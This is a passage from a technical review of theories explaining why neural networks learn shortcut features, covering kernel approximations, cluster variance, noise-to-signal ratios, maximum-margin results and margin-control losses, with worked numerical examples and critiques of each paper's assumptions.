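Two approximations make the kernel tractable. The first replaces $h(u)$ with the parabola $\frac{815}{3072}(1+u)^2$, which is 6% too high for inputs that point the same way and 17% too low for inputs at right angles. The second lets the random variation around the class means shrink towards zero, so that an average over the data can be computed from just the values at $m$ and $-m$.

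Theorem 1 is the result for a linear kernel described earlier, in which both cues merge into a single kernel feature. The approximate ReLU kernel has two kernel features (Theorem 2). If $\theta$ is the angle between $x$ and $m$, they are

$$\phi_1(x)=\frac{\|x\|}{\|m\|}\cdot\frac{1+\cos^2\theta}{2},\qquad \phi_2(x)=\frac{\|x\|}{\|m\|}\cos\theta.$$

The first has the same value at $x$ and $-x$, while the second changes sign. Both have the eigenvalue $0.53\,\|m\|^2$ and mix the two cues, so ranking these kernel features by strength does not show which cue the network relies on more.

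To find the preference, Hermann and colleagues ask how much the fitted function depends on the scale of each cue. They recompute the function as if the class average had changed from $m$ to $(b_1a_1\mu_1,\,b_2a_2\mu_2)$, then measure its alignment $\gamma$ with the original function. The alignment is 1 if the two functions are proportional. The sensitivity $\zeta_i$ is a derivative of $\gamma$ with respect to $b_i$ at $b_1=b_2=1$, and they use the lowest-order derivative that differs between the cues. Theorem 4 puts this at the ninth derivative, where

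$$|\zeta_1|-|\zeta_2|=\frac{5670}{\|m\|^{18}}\,(a_1a_2\mu_1\mu_2)^8\left(a_1^2\mu_1^2-a_2^2\mu_2^2\right).$$

Only the last factor can be negative, so the network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product $a_i\mu_i$.

Suppose cue 1 has an amplification of 2 and a mean of 0.5, while cue 2 has an amplification of 1 and a mean of 2. If each cue has variance 1 before amplification, their predictivities are about 0.69 and 0.98. The products of amplification and mean are 1 and 2, so the network is more sensitive to cue 2, even though cue 1 is amplified twice as much. It would be more sensitive to cue 1 only if cue 1's amplification exceeded 4. When the predictivities are closer, a small difference in amplification is enough to make the network more sensitive to the less predictive cue. For predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, this happens once the less predictive cue's amplification is 1.24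 times as large.

Hermann and colleagues describe the result in the first example as a bias towards the less available feature, but an optimal classifier would also rely more on cue 2. Unlike their experimental measure of bias, the theorem does not subtract the optimal classifier's reliance. It therefore indicates over-reliance only when the cue with the larger product is not the more predictive one. This is clearest when the two cues are equally predictive, and the model always relies more on the more amplified one.

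The effect first appears in the ninth derivative because the alignment barely responds to scale. Working through the definitions gives

$$\gamma=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\tan^8(\theta/2)}},$$

where $\theta$ is now the angle between the old and new class averages. For a small change in either $b_1$ or $b_2$, this angle is proportional to the change, so the alignment falls with the eighth power of the change. The eighth-order term is the same for both cues, and a difference appears one order later. If two cues have equal signal magnitude, doubling one of them turns the class average by 18 degrees but lowers the alignment by only 0.00000024. The theorem gives the direction of a preference, but an effect this small cannot account for the size of the biases that Hermann and colleagues measure in trained networks.

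The assumption of small random variation also means that the theorem compares two signal magnitudes, and that splitting each into availability and predictivity is arbitrary. If the variation shrinks while the means stay fixed, both cues predict nearly every label, whatever their means. The predictivities of 0.69 and 0.98 in the example hold for variance 1, which is outside the range of the approximation. Within that range, a cue with $a=2$ and $\mu=0.5$ produces the same inputs as one with $a=1$ and $\mu=1$.

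Hermann and colleagues checked both approximations by fitting kernel models to 50 training samples, once with the parabola and once with the actual ReLU kernel. Both fits reproduced the predicted pattern, which supports replacing the kernel with a parabola. But the smallest class mean in these samples was 0.1, ten times the standard deviation of 0.01, so the check does not cover cues that sometimes fail.

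### Cluster size and within-cluster variance

Lim and colleagues call the assumption of small variation "somewhat risky", because real examples vary widely around their averages. They keep the variation and instead simplify the network by making it linear. Their training data form clusters, such as waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on water and landbirds on land. Cluster $k$ contains a share $\pi_k$ of the examples and has mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$ in every direction. The shortcut agrees with the label in the large clusters and conflicts with it in the small ones.

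Proposition 3.1 gives the kernel features. Each is a projection of the input onto an eigenvector of the matrix $\sum_k\pi_k\mu_k\mu_k^{\top}$, with eigenvalue

$$\lambda_i=S+\alpha_i,\qquad S=\sum_k\pi_k\sigma_k^2.$$

Here $S$ is the average variance within clusters, and $\alpha_i$ is the eigenvalue of the matrix. If the cluster means are orthogonal, each cluster has its own kernel feature and $\alpha_k=\pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2$. Under squared error, the remaining error along a kernel feature shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ is time. If the means also have equal length, the network therefore fits larger clusters first.

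Learning a cluster first need not give it more influence in the end. Proposition 3.2 gives the size of each weight once training has converged, again for means at right angles:

$$|w_k|=\frac{\pi_k\|\mu_k\|}{S+\pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2}.$$

Suppose each class has one cluster with 45% of the data and one with 5%, and all four means have length 1.

| Average variance $S$ | Speed of large relative to small cluster | Weight for large cluster | Weight for small cluster | Ratio of weights |
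|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 6.5 |

When clusters have no variance, their size affects only how fast the network learns them. Variance makes every weight add random variation to the output for all examples, including those in other clusters. A large weight for a small cluster helps 5% of the examples but adds noise to all of them, so the best fit reduces that weight most. If every cluster has a variance of 0.1, the trained network correctly classifies 98% of the examples in the large clusters and 80% of those in the small ones. With four clusters of equal size, it would correctly classify 94% in each.

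Lim and colleagues conclude that kernel features with larger eigenvalues have more influence on the trained network. This holds in their setting because a larger cluster raises both the eigenvalue and the weight. But the formula can also be written as $|w_k|=\pi_k\|\mu_k\|/\lambda_k$, with the eigenvalue in the denominator, so the weight falls if greater variance raises the eigenvalue while the cluster stays the same. In the table, the ratio of speeds and the ratio of weights always multiply to 9, the ratio of cluster sizes, so as variance narrows the gap in speed, it widens the gap in final weights.

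A longer cluster mean also raises the eigenvalue and can lower the weight, which Lim and colleagues list as a limitation of using eigenvalues to judge influence after training. With $S=0.1$, doubling the length of a large cluster's mean raises the eigenvalue from 0.55 to 1.9 and lowers the weight from 0.82 to 0.47. But the output at the centre of the cluster, which is the weight times the length of the mean, rises from 0.82 to 0.95. A larger signal still has more effect on the output, in line with the preference that Hermann and colleagues derive.

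Assuming that clusters are at right angles leaves out an important part of the shortcut problem, the cues that clusters share. Under this assumption, waterbirds on water have nothing in common with landbirds on water, so the small clusters in the table do badly because they are rare rather than because a shared cue misleads the network. The general form of Proposition 3.2 does allow shared cues. For example, the core cue can have mean $+1$ or $-1$ according to the label, while the shortcut has a mean that agrees with the label in 90% of examples.

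The kernel features are then the sum and the difference of the two cues. With a noise variance of 0.1, the sum has an eigenvalue of 1.9 and the difference has an eigenvalue of 0.3, so the network learns the sum about six times as fast. Until it learns the difference, it puts equal weight on the core cue and the shortcut. Its final weights depend on the noise variance. Without noise, the weights are 1 on the core cue and 0 on the shortcut. They are 0.81 and 0.14 with a variance of 0.1, and 0.40 and 0.24 with a variance of 1.

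Some of this reliance on the shortcut is justified, because a noisy core cue leaves the label uncertain and the shortcut adds information about it. The weights in Proposition 3.2 are those of the best linear fit under squared error, so any method that finds this fit will produce them, whether or not it uses gradient descent. The proposition explains why a trained linear model favours common combinations of cues, but it does not show that gradient descent is biased towards one of several equally good solutions.

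Lim and colleagues tested the role of variance in a two-layer ReLU network trained on four clusters in the plane, with means equally far from the origin. When the variance was very small, changing the cluster sizes did not move the decision boundary. When it was large, the boundary tilted in favour of the larger clusters. They also found that this preference for larger clusters persisted when training controlled the margin.

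### Noise-to-signal ratios early in training

Yang and colleagues analyse a nonlinear two-layer network, but only during early training, when it behaves almost like a linear model of its inputs. They assume that all the core and shortcut vectors in the inputs, $v_c$ and $v_s$, are at right angles to each other. In this model, different properties determine which cue dominates at different points in training.

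In the first steps, the contributions of the two cues to the output grow in proportion to

$$n_c\|v_c\|^2\quad\text{(core)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad (n_{c,s}-n_{c',s})\|v_s\|^2\quad\text{(shortcut)}.$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of examples in the class, and $n_{c,s}$ and $n_{c',s}$ are the numbers of examples that carry the shortcut in that class and in the other class. Suppose each class has 500 examples, and the shortcut appears in 450 examples of one class and 50 of the other. If both vectors have length 1, the core cue leads by 500 to 400. If the shortcut vector has length 2, the shortcut leads by 1,600 to 500. Frequency and signal magnitude matter at this stage, but the noise-to-signal ratio does not.

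The ratio becomes important later, when the linear approximation reaches its best parameters. Let $R_c$ and $R_s$ be the noise-to-signal ratios of the core cue and the shortcut. For an example that follows the shortcut, Theorem 4.3 limits the core cue's contribution to

$$|f(v_c)|\le\frac{\sqrt2\,R_s}{R_c}+\text{error terms}.$$

The error terms shrink as the number of training examples $n$ and the number of input coordinates $d$ grow. The theorem requires classes of equal size, and both $n$ and the number of hidden units must be at least $d^{1+\alpha}$ for some fixed $\alpha$ between 0 and ¼. Exceptions to the shortcut must also be rare, with their number in the class growing no faster than $n^{1-\gamma}$ for some positive $\gamma$.

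With $R_s=0.03$ and $R_c=0.3$, the main term is 0.14. The target output is $+1$ or $-1$, so the core cue can supply only a small part of it. If the two ratios are equal, the main term is 1.41, which exceeds the target and so doesn't limit how much of it the core cue can supply.

The condition on exceptions is easy to overlook, but the result depends heavily on it. With $\gamma=0.5$, a training set of 10,000 examples could have on the order of 100 exceptions. A fixed share, such as 5%, violates the condition as the training set grows. A simplified version shows why this matters. Let each cue be a single coordinate with mean $+1$ or $-1$, with $R_c=0.3$ and $R_s=0.03$ as before. The core cue alone then predicts 99.96% of labels, and the best linear fit has these weights:

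| Exceptions to the shortcut | Weight on core cue | Weight on shortcut | Average output on an exception (target $+1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.99 | No exceptions |
| 1% | 0.31 | 0.68 | −0.37 |
| 5% | 0.68 | 0.29 | +0.39 |

With 1% exceptions, the fit follows the shortcut and gets most exceptions wrong, even though the core cue is more predictive. The two weights are equal at about 2.2% exceptions, and by 5% the fit follows the core cue. The noise-to-signal ratios are the same in every row, so a shortcut with little noise dominates only if it rarely fails.

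The bound also depends only on the ratio of $R_s$ to $R_c$, so it can stay the same while the core cue's predictivity changes a lot. With $R_s=0.1$ and $R_c=1$, the main term is again 0.14, but in the single-coordinate version the core cue predicts only 84% of labels, while a shortcut with 1% exceptions predicts 99%. A classifier that mostly followed the shortcut would be making good use of the training data. Yang and colleagues describe the network as relying on the shortcut even though the core cue is more predictive, which is true for $R_c=0.3$ but not for $R_c=1$.

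Their Colored MNIST data meet the condition on exceptions well, since 99.5% of the training images in each class share a colour. During the first two epochs, the network's output on these images depended almost entirely on colour. After ordinary training, accuracy on the worst combination of digit class and colour was 0%. On Waterbirds, where about 5% of the training images are exceptions, accuracy on the worst group was 62.6%. This difference is consistent with exceptions being important, although the images, the networks and the use of pretraining also differed.

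Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary photographs from a subset of ImageNet. They grouped the insect images by the network's output at epoch 8, and green leaves distinguished one of the groups. The network still relied on the leaves at the end of training. This supports the claim that shortcuts appear early, but nobody measured the signal magnitude or noise of the leaves, so the result doesn't identify what made them easy to learn.

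The theorem covers only the early phase of training. To explain why the shortcut remains important afterwards, Yang and colleagues argue informally that it already brings the loss close to zero on most examples, and that the network later memorises the exceptions. This argument resembles gradient starvation.

### Three meanings of noise

In these theories, "noise" can mean examples on which a cue fails, random variation along the cue, or coordinates unrelated to the label. These kinds of noise have different effects, and each theory treats them differently.

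| Theory | Examples on which the cue fails | Random variation along the cue | Irrelevant coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient starvation (2020) | Weaken agreement with the labels | Increases strength | Can form strong kernel features |
| Hermann and colleagues, Theorem 4 | Absent in the limit | Shrinks to zero | None |
| Lim and colleagues | Form the small clusters | Shifts final weight to large clusters | Get zero weight with unlimited data |
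| Yang and colleagues, Theorem 4.3 | Must be rare | Must be greater for the core cue, relative to signal | Require many training examples |

A cue can fail because the example is mislabelled, the cue is absent, or the cue points to the wrong class. Each of these lowers the cue's predictivity, so we can explain a preference for a cue that rarely fails without appealing to availability.

Noise in a cue can leave its predictivity almost unchanged. In the single-coordinate example, raising the noise-to-signal ratio from 0.03 to 0.3 causes the cue to fail on only 0.04% of examples. But the cue then matches the target values of $+1$ and $-1$ less closely, so a squared-error fit shifts weight to a cleaner cue. Cross-entropy does not penalise variation among confidently correct outputs in the same way, so this argument does not apply to it unchanged.

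Hermann and colleagues added random noise to the backgrounds of bird photographs, and the networks then relied more on the bird. Random variation increases a cue's strength, so if strength alone determined preference, one might expect the networks to rely more on the background. But pixel noise also obscures the background and adds variation unrelated to it, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of random variation along the background cue.

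Irrelevant coordinates leave both cues unchanged, but they let a network fit exceptions to a shortcut without learning the core cue. With unlimited data, a linear model gives these coordinates zero weight. In a finite training set, however, some match the labels by chance. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples and 10,000 irrelevant coordinates, each with variance 1. After one gradient step of size 1 from zero weights, these coordinates together move the output on a typical training example about 10 units towards its label, because that example helped set their weights. A cue of magnitude 1 that always agrees with the label moves it by 1. On a new example, the irrelevant coordinates add zero on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.2.

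Yang and colleagues' analysis keeps such memorisation small by requiring $n$ to be at least $d^{1+\alpha}$. This condition is hard to meet with photographs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, so with $\alpha=0.2$ the theorem would require about 1.6 million training images, whereas the version of Waterbirds that Hermann and colleagues generated has 5,694.

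## Margin in theories of fully trained classifiers

Under cross-entropy without a weight penalty, a linear classifier that gets every training label right can always lower the loss by scaling up its weights. The weights grow without bound, but their direction converges to the one with the largest margin. Some theories of simplicity bias start from this endpoint. They hold that a trained classifier relies on a cue because the cue helps enlarge the margin, whether or not the classifier learned it early.

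### From the average example to the nearest

Each step of gradient descent moves the weights along the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label and by the factor $1/(1+e^{q_i})$, where $q_i$ is the signed logit of example $i$. When the weights are zero, this factor is ½ for every example, so the first step moves them along the average of label times input.

Later steps depend less on the average. In a linear classifier, the signed logit of an example is its distance from the boundary times the length of the weight vector. If two examples are at distances of 0.1 and 0.2, the nearer one's factor is about 150 times the other's when the weight vector has length 50, and about 22,000 times when it has length 100. Eventually only the nearest examples matter, and the weight vector points along a weighted sum of them. Only the maximum-margin classifier has this property. Lyu, Wang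 and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, credit this result to Soudry and colleagues, who proved it in 2018 for linear classifiers with any initial weights.

The same classifier can also be described as the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a signed logit of at least 1, and its margin is 1 divided by its length. Relying on a cue adds little to this length if small weights on it are enough to classify many examples.

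### Two cues that change places

An example with two cues shows how margin differs from signal magnitude. Cue A is the label times a number drawn uniformly between 0.1 and 1, and cue B is always 0.3 times the label. Each cue predicts every label. The average of label times input is 0.55 for A and 0.30 for B, so the first gradient step favours A.

The maximum-margin classifier gives B three times the weight of A. In the examples nearest the boundary, A is only 0.1 and B is 0.3, so this weighting gives the largest margin, 0.32. Using B alone would give a margin of 0.3, and using A alone would give 0.1.

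The exponential loss $e^{-yf(x)}$ is nearly equal to cross-entropy at large logits and gives simpler equations, so we use it here to calculate how long the change takes. The table shows continuous-time gradient descent from zero weights, with one unit of time equal to one step at a learning rate of 1. Its last column covers test inputs on which the two cues indicate different labels.

| Training time | Weight on B divided by weight on A | Conflicts in which the classifier follows A |
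|---|---|---|
| First step | 0.55 | 93% |
| About 2,600 | 1 | 78% |
| About $10^{14}$ | 1.83 | 50% |
| Limit | 3 | 11% |

By the time the two weights are equal, the average loss has already fallen to 0.003, and most people would have stopped training. The theorem about the limit is correct, but anyone who tested this classifier after an ordinary training run would conclude that it prefers A. Signal magnitude and margin give opposite rankings of which cue is easier to learn, and in this case the ranking by signal magnitude describes every classifier that a researcher could train in practice.

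Cue B also has no random variation, so noise level favours it too. The example separates margin from signal magnitude but not from noise.

### Margin in input space and in hidden space

For a linear classifier, the margin is a distance between inputs. For a network, the quantity that training tends to increase is different. Lyu and Li, whose 2020 theorem Lyu and colleagues restate, considered networks in which multiplying every parameter by $c$ multiplies the logit by $c^L$. In a two-layer ReLU network without offsets, $L$ is 2. The relevant quantity is the normalised margin,

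$$\gamma(\theta)=\frac{\min_i y_i f_\theta(x_i)}{\|\theta\|^L},$$

which is the smallest signed logit after adjusting for the size of the parameters. Once the loss is low enough, gradient descent with very small steps converges to a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for maximising $\gamma$. Such a direction need not have the largest $\gamma$, and $\gamma$ is not a distance between images.

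*Gradient Starvation* draws the same distinction in terms of hidden space. Maximum-margin results for networks apply to the hidden activations, and a classifier with a large margin there can have a small margin in the input space. Suppose one cue takes the values ±0.1 and another the values ±1, and a fixed hidden layer multiplies the first by 100. In the hidden space the cues are ±10 and ±1, so the maximum-margin classifier weights them 10 to 1 and has a margin of 10.05. In the input space, the same boundary has a margin of only 0.101, although another boundary has a margin of 1.005.

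This is why the two-moons experiment does not contradict the theory of maximum margins. A curved boundary would have a larger margin in the input plane, but the theory does not require the network to maximise that margin.

Pezeshki and colleagues also estimated input margins for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, by searching for small changes to each image that would change the network's answer. After ordinary training, accuracy fell from 92.8% on the original images to 30.1% on the altered ones. With spectral decoupling, it fell from 92.9% to 67.7%. A larger input margin was therefore possible without lowering accuracy on the original images, but ordinary training did not produce it. The experiment does not show whether the hidden margin was large, because it measured only the network's response to changes in the input.

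### When a two-layer network reaches the largest margin

Lyu and colleagues prove that one kind of nonlinear network reaches the largest normalised margin. The network has two layers of weights and uses the Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of replacing them with zero. The training set must be linearly separable and symmetric, meaning that for every input $x$ it also contains $-x$ with the opposite label. If the initial weights are small enough and some technical conditions hold, training with very small gradient steps leads to the maximum-margin linear classifier with probability at least $1-2^{-(m-1)}$, where $m$ is the number of hidden units. With ten hidden units, the probability is at least 99.8%.

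The proof covers the whole of training. While the weights are close to zero, each hidden unit turns towards the average of label times input or towards the negative of that average. The network then behaves like one with only two hidden units, which slowly turn towards the maximum-margin direction. A symmetric sample of cues A and B meets the proof's main conditions, so a network of this kind would favour A early in training and B by the end, as the linear classifier does.

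Training may not maximise the margin when the data are not symmetric. Lyu and colleagues show that adding three positively labelled points to any linearly separable training set can make the network converge to a straight boundary even though a bent one would have a larger normalised margin. One point lies far out in the direction of the original maximum-margin classifier, and the other two lie just on the positive side of its boundary, far apart from each other. The distant point dominates the average of label times input, so the hidden units align with it early. This early alignment determines the final classifier, and the network never reaches the solution with the larger margin.

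### Why a sufficient core cue is not enough

Maximum-margin theory has trouble explaining why classifiers rely on shortcuts. Nagarajan and colleagues consider a core cue that equals the label and a shortcut that takes the values ±1 and usually agrees with the label. If the training set contains at least one exception to the shortcut in each class, the maximum-margin classifier ignores the shortcut. Putting weight on it would raise the signed logits of the majority but lower those of the exceptions by the same amount, and the margin depends on the example with the lowest signed logit. The proportion of examples that follow the shortcut, whether 60% or 99%, makes no difference, because duplicating examples doesn't change the maximum-margin classifier.

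Yet in practice classifiers do rely on shortcuts even when the core cue is sufficient. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this partly to "geometric skew". In real data, the core cue varies across examples, and some are harder to classify from it than others. A large group is likely to contain harder examples than a small one. The majority, in which the shortcut agrees with the label, is therefore harder to separate by the core cue than the minority of exceptions.

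For example, suppose there is one core coordinate, whose value is 0.1 times the label for the hardest majority example and 0.5 times the label for the hardest exception. A classifier that uses only the core coordinate needs a weight of 10 to bring every signed logit up to 1. If it also uses a shortcut of ±1, a core weight of 3.33 and a shortcut weight of 0.67 are enough. The majority example gets $0.33+0.67=1$ and the exception gets $1.67-0.67=1$. The length of the weight vector drops from 10 to 3.4, so the maximum-margin classifier uses the shortcut. If the shortcut later reverses, this classifier gets every example with a core value below 0.2 times its label wrong.

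If $d_{\text{maj}}$ and $d_{\text{min}}$ are the smallest core values in the two groups, the shortcut weight in this case is

$$w_{\text{sp}}=\frac{d_{\text{min}}-d_{\text{maj}}}{d_{\text{min}}+d_{\text{maj}}}.$$

It is zero when the two groups' hardest examples are equally hard, and it approaches 1 as the majority's hardest example approaches the boundary.

The general theorem allows any number of core coordinates. Let $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ be the length of the shortest weight vector that classifies the whole training set from the core cue with signed logits of at least 1, and let $\|w_{\text{min}}\|$ be the corresponding length for the exceptions alone. If $r=\|w_{\text{min}}\|/\|w_{\text{all}}\|$, then for a shortcut of ±1,

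$$1-2\sqrt r\;\le\; w_{\text{sp}}\;\le\;\frac1r-1.$$

In the case just described, $r=0.2$ and the bounds are 0.11 and 4, a wide range around the actual value of 0.67. The bounds are most useful at extreme values of $r$. When exceptions are so easy that $r=0.01$, the shortcut weight is at least 0.8, and when $r$ is close to 1, the weight must be close to zero.

The theorem assumes that larger groups are harder to separate. Nagarajan and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits passed through a random ReLU layer and found that the required length grows with the number of examples. They suspect this is because larger samples include rarer and harder images, but they do not prove it. On the same digits, a maximum-margin classifier became steadily less accurate on images with the shortcut reversed as the shortcut became more reliable in training.

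So frequency affects the maximum-margin classifier only indirectly, because new majority examples may include harder ones. Duplicating existing examples does not change the classifier.

### Frequency before the limit

Duplicates do affect a classifier trained for a finite time. Nagarajan and colleagues call this second effect statistical skew and demonstrate it on the data where the maximum-margin classifier ignores the shortcut. If the shortcut takes the value ±1 and matches the label on a share $p$ of the examples, the first training step moves the shortcut weight by an amount proportional to $2p-1$. Later steps stop increasing this weight, but it takes very long to become unimportant.

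With the exponential loss and $p=0.9$, the shortcut weight approaches $\tfrac12\ln 9\approx1.1$, while the core weight grows roughly as $\ln(0.6t)$. The shortcut weight is 17% of the core weight after 1,000 units of time and still 8% after a million. The ratio goes to zero, as maximum-margin theory requires, but halving it means squaring the training time.

To test this in networks, Nagarajan and colleagues started with a set of images in which the shortcut agreed with the label exactly half the time, with the same core images in both halves. They then duplicated the images in which the shortcut agreed with the label until there were ten times as many of them as of the others. A fully connected network on digits and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 both became more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut when trained on the duplicated set. Frequency can explain this difference, but margin cannot, because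 the margins in the two training sets were identical in any space.

### Large shortcuts and memorised exceptions

Geometric skew requires a core cue that varies in difficulty. Puli and colleagues show that a maximum-margin classifier can rely mainly on a shortcut even when the core cue has no variation at all. Their input is

$$x=[\,Bz,\;y,\;\delta\,],$$

where $y$ is the label, $z$ is a shortcut that agrees with it with probability $\rho$, and $B$ sets the shortcut's size. The vector $\delta$ contains $d-2$ coordinates of random noise with variance 1.

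Without $\delta$, these would be the data on which the shortcut is useless. Adding $\delta$ lets a classifier memorise the exceptions by weighting the noise coordinates in proportion to the sum of label times noise over the exceptions. Each exception's signed logit then rises in proportion to $d$. On all other examples, the logit changes by a random amount of typical size $\sqrt{kd}$ on the same scale, where $k$ is the number of exceptions. This change is comparatively small when $d$ is much larger than $k$.

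Using the shortcut and memorising the exceptions can require much smaller weights than using the core cue, which alone needs a weight of 1. Suppose $B=10$, with $k=10$ exceptions and $d=10{,}000$ noise coordinates. A shortcut weight of 0.1 gives ordinary examples a signed logit of 1 and exceptions a signed logit of −1. Memorisation must then add 2 to each exception's signed logit, which requires noise weights with a squared length of about $4k/d=0.004$. Adding the shortcut's $0.1^2=0.01$ gives a total squared length of 0.014, compared with 1 for the core cue. Random overlaps between the noise vectors raise this total somewhat, but it remains far below 1.

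The theorem of Puli and colleagues makes this precise. For large enough training sets of $n$ examples, the shortcut contributes more to the logit than the core cue does, with probability at least $1-1/(3n)$, if

$$k<\frac{n}{10},\qquad d\ge C_1k\log(3n),\qquad B>C_2\sqrt{\frac dk}$$

for some constants $C_1$ and $C_2$. The last condition makes the shortcut's cost, $1/B^2$, small compared with the cost of memorisation. It is sufficient but probably far from necessary. Read literally, it demands a larger shortcut when there are fewer exceptions, although fewer exceptions make the shortcut more useful.

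The conditions also allow $d$ to be smaller than $n$, so the result does not require more parameters than examples. In an experiment with 300 coordinates, 1,000 training examples and $B=10$, the shortcut agreed with 90% of training labels and 10% of test labels. After 50,000 passes through the data, the training loss was about $10^{-9}$, yet test accuracy was below 40%. The classifier was right on about 90% of the test examples that followed the shortcut and about 30% of those that did not.

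Puli and colleagues argue that simplicity bias early in training cannot explain why a classifier still neglects a better cue later, whereas a preference built into the endpoint of training can. This is an advantage of the margin account. But their data cannot show which property makes the shortcut attractive in practice, because margin and signal magnitude both favour it, whereas they favour different cues in the case of A and B. The average of label times input is 8 for the shortcut and 1 for the core cue, so signal magnitude and frequency favour the shortcut from the first training step.

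### Margin control

If large margins cause the problem, one remedy is to stop rewarding them. Puli and colleagues call this margin control, but by "margin" they mean an example's signed logit, not its distance to the decision boundary. Doubling all the weights of a linear classifier doubles the signed logits but leaves the distances unchanged. The losses they propose fall as the signed logit rises to a target value and then increase, so training pushes every example's signed logit towards that value.

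For their linear data with $d<n$, they prove that a classifier with equal signed logits on all training examples must put all its weight on the core cue. The shortcut and the noise vary from example to example, so a classifier that used them would produce unequal logits.

This proof assumes that the core cue has no variation of its own. With cues A and B, the only linear classifier with equal signed logits uses B and ignores A. If A were the core cue and B the shortcut, margin control would make the classifier depend entirely on the shortcut. Margin control selects the cue that gives the most uniform output, which need not be the core one.

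Puli and colleagues tested four such losses, including spectral decoupling, on Waterbirds and two other datasets. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is gender. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments and the shortcut is mentions of demographic groups. The table gives accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut with the lowest accuracy, with the range across the four losses.

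| Dataset | Ordinary training, tuned with shortcut labels | Margin control, tuned with shortcut labels | Ordinary training, tuned without | Margin control, tuned without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% | 57.5% | 70.3–76.7% |
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% | 69.1% | 74.5–78.7% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% | 60.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

Every loss did better than ordinary training, but each figure averages only two runs, and on CelebA the result for ordinary training tuned with shortcut labels had a standard deviation of 9.4 points. Margins may not have caused the gains, because keeping the logits small should also reduce gradient starvation.

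### Shortcuts that survive margin control

Lim and colleagues challenge the margin explanation. For a linear network trained with spectral decoupling, which penalises the squared logits with strength $\lambda$, they prove that the ratios between the network's weights approach those under squared error as $\lambda$ goes to infinity. A very strong penalty keeps every logit close to zero, where all examples have the same gradient factor of ½, so confident examples no longer lose influence. Training then becomes a least-squares problem, and its solution can favour a shortcut, as their analysis of clusters with internal variance showed.

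This result is compatible with the proof that margin control removes the shortcut, because the two concern different data. In the model of Puli and colleagues, the core cue fits the labels exactly, so the least-squares solution also uses only that cue. In the clusters of Lim and colleagues, the core cue varies within each class, no linear classifier can give every example the same signed logit, and a shortcut that averages out some of the variation improves the fit. Whether margin control removes the shortcut in these linear models therefore depends on the noise in the core cue.

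The proof covers only linear networks and an infinitely strong penalty. For the moderate penalties used in practice, Lim and colleagues rely on experiments. In their two-layer ReLU network, the decision boundary at $\lambda=1$ matched the one from squared error. They also fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA with cross-entropy, squared error and spectral decoupling at $\lambda=0.1$. Under all three losses, its test predictions agreed slightly more often with a "shortcut label" than with the true one (about 83% versus 82% on Waterbirds and 95.3% versus 95.1% on CelebA).

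These small differences are weak evidence, partly because of how Lim and colleagues chose the shortcut label. For each combination of bird and background, they used the label that the network predicted most often on the test set. The network classified 47% of waterbirds on land as waterbirds, so their shortcut label became "landbird". A label chosen this way must match that network's predictions at least as often as the true label does. The agreement hardly changed under the penalty, which is more informative.

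Even that finding is compatible with the gains Puli and colleagues report. They tuned the penalty, learning rate and weight decay for each dataset and measured accuracy on the worst group, whereas Lim and colleagues fixed these settings and measured accuracy on the whole test set. A penalty could raise accuracy on the worst group considerably without changing overall accuracy much.

The margin explanation is strongest when the core cue is free of noise, because the least-squares solution then does not use the shortcut, but the maximum-margin classifier may. When the core cue is noisy, a linear model trained with squared error can favour the shortcut even though it has no tendency to maximise margins.

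## Nonlinearity and input dimension in theories of feature learning

The linearised theories hold a network's kernel fixed, so training can only reweight directions the kernel already contains. In an ordinary network, the first-layer weights also change, and hidden units can turn towards input directions that predict the label. Theories of feature learning describe this change. In these theories, a cue is easy to learn if gradient descent finds its direction quickly. This depends mainly on how nonlinear the cue's rule is and how many other coordinates the input has.

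### A linear cue and a slab cue

In Theorem 1 of Shah and colleagues, two input coordinates each determine the label. The first equals the label. The second is a 3-slab cue, which is 0 for every negative example and +1 or −1, equally often, for positive ones, so separating the classes on this coordinate takes two thresholds, one on each side of zero. The other $d-2$ coordinates are random noise with variance 1.

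The network has $k$ hidden ReLU units. Their output weights stay at $\pm1/\sqrt k$, and training changes only the first-layer weights, which start small. The loss is the hinge loss $\max(0,1-yf(x))$, which reaches zero once an example's signed logit is 1. Given at least on the order of $d^2$ examples, mini-batch gradient descent makes the test error very small, and the weights of every hidden unit have these sizes with high probability:

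| Coordinates | Size of weight |
|---|---|
| Linear cue | $\frac{2}{\sqrt k}\left(1-\frac{c}{\sqrt{\log d}}\right)$, plus a small error |
| Slab cue | At most of order $\frac{1}{\sqrt{dk}\,\log d}$ |
| All noise coordinates together | At most of order $\frac{1}{\sqrt k\,\log d}$ |

The linear weight is therefore larger than the slab weight by a factor of at least order $\sqrt d\log d$. The slab weight hardly moves from its initial value.

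The reason is that gradient descent changes a hidden unit's weight on a coordinate in proportion to an average over the training examples. Each example on which the unit is active contributes the label times the coordinate, and the others contribute zero. For the linear cue, this product is always 1, and a unit is initially active on about half the examples, so the average is about 0.5. For the slab cue, the product is 0 for negative examples and +1 or −1 for positive ones, depending on which of two slabs they lie in. The +1 and −1 contributions cancel unless the unit is active more often on one of these slabs than on the other.

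The initial weights do create a slight imbalance. If a unit has weight $w_1$ on the linear cue, $w_2$ on the slab cue and noise weights of length $\|\bar w\|$, the average for the slab cue is

$$\frac14\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{w_1+w_2}{\|\bar w\|}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{w_1-w_2}{\|\bar w\|}\right)\right],$$

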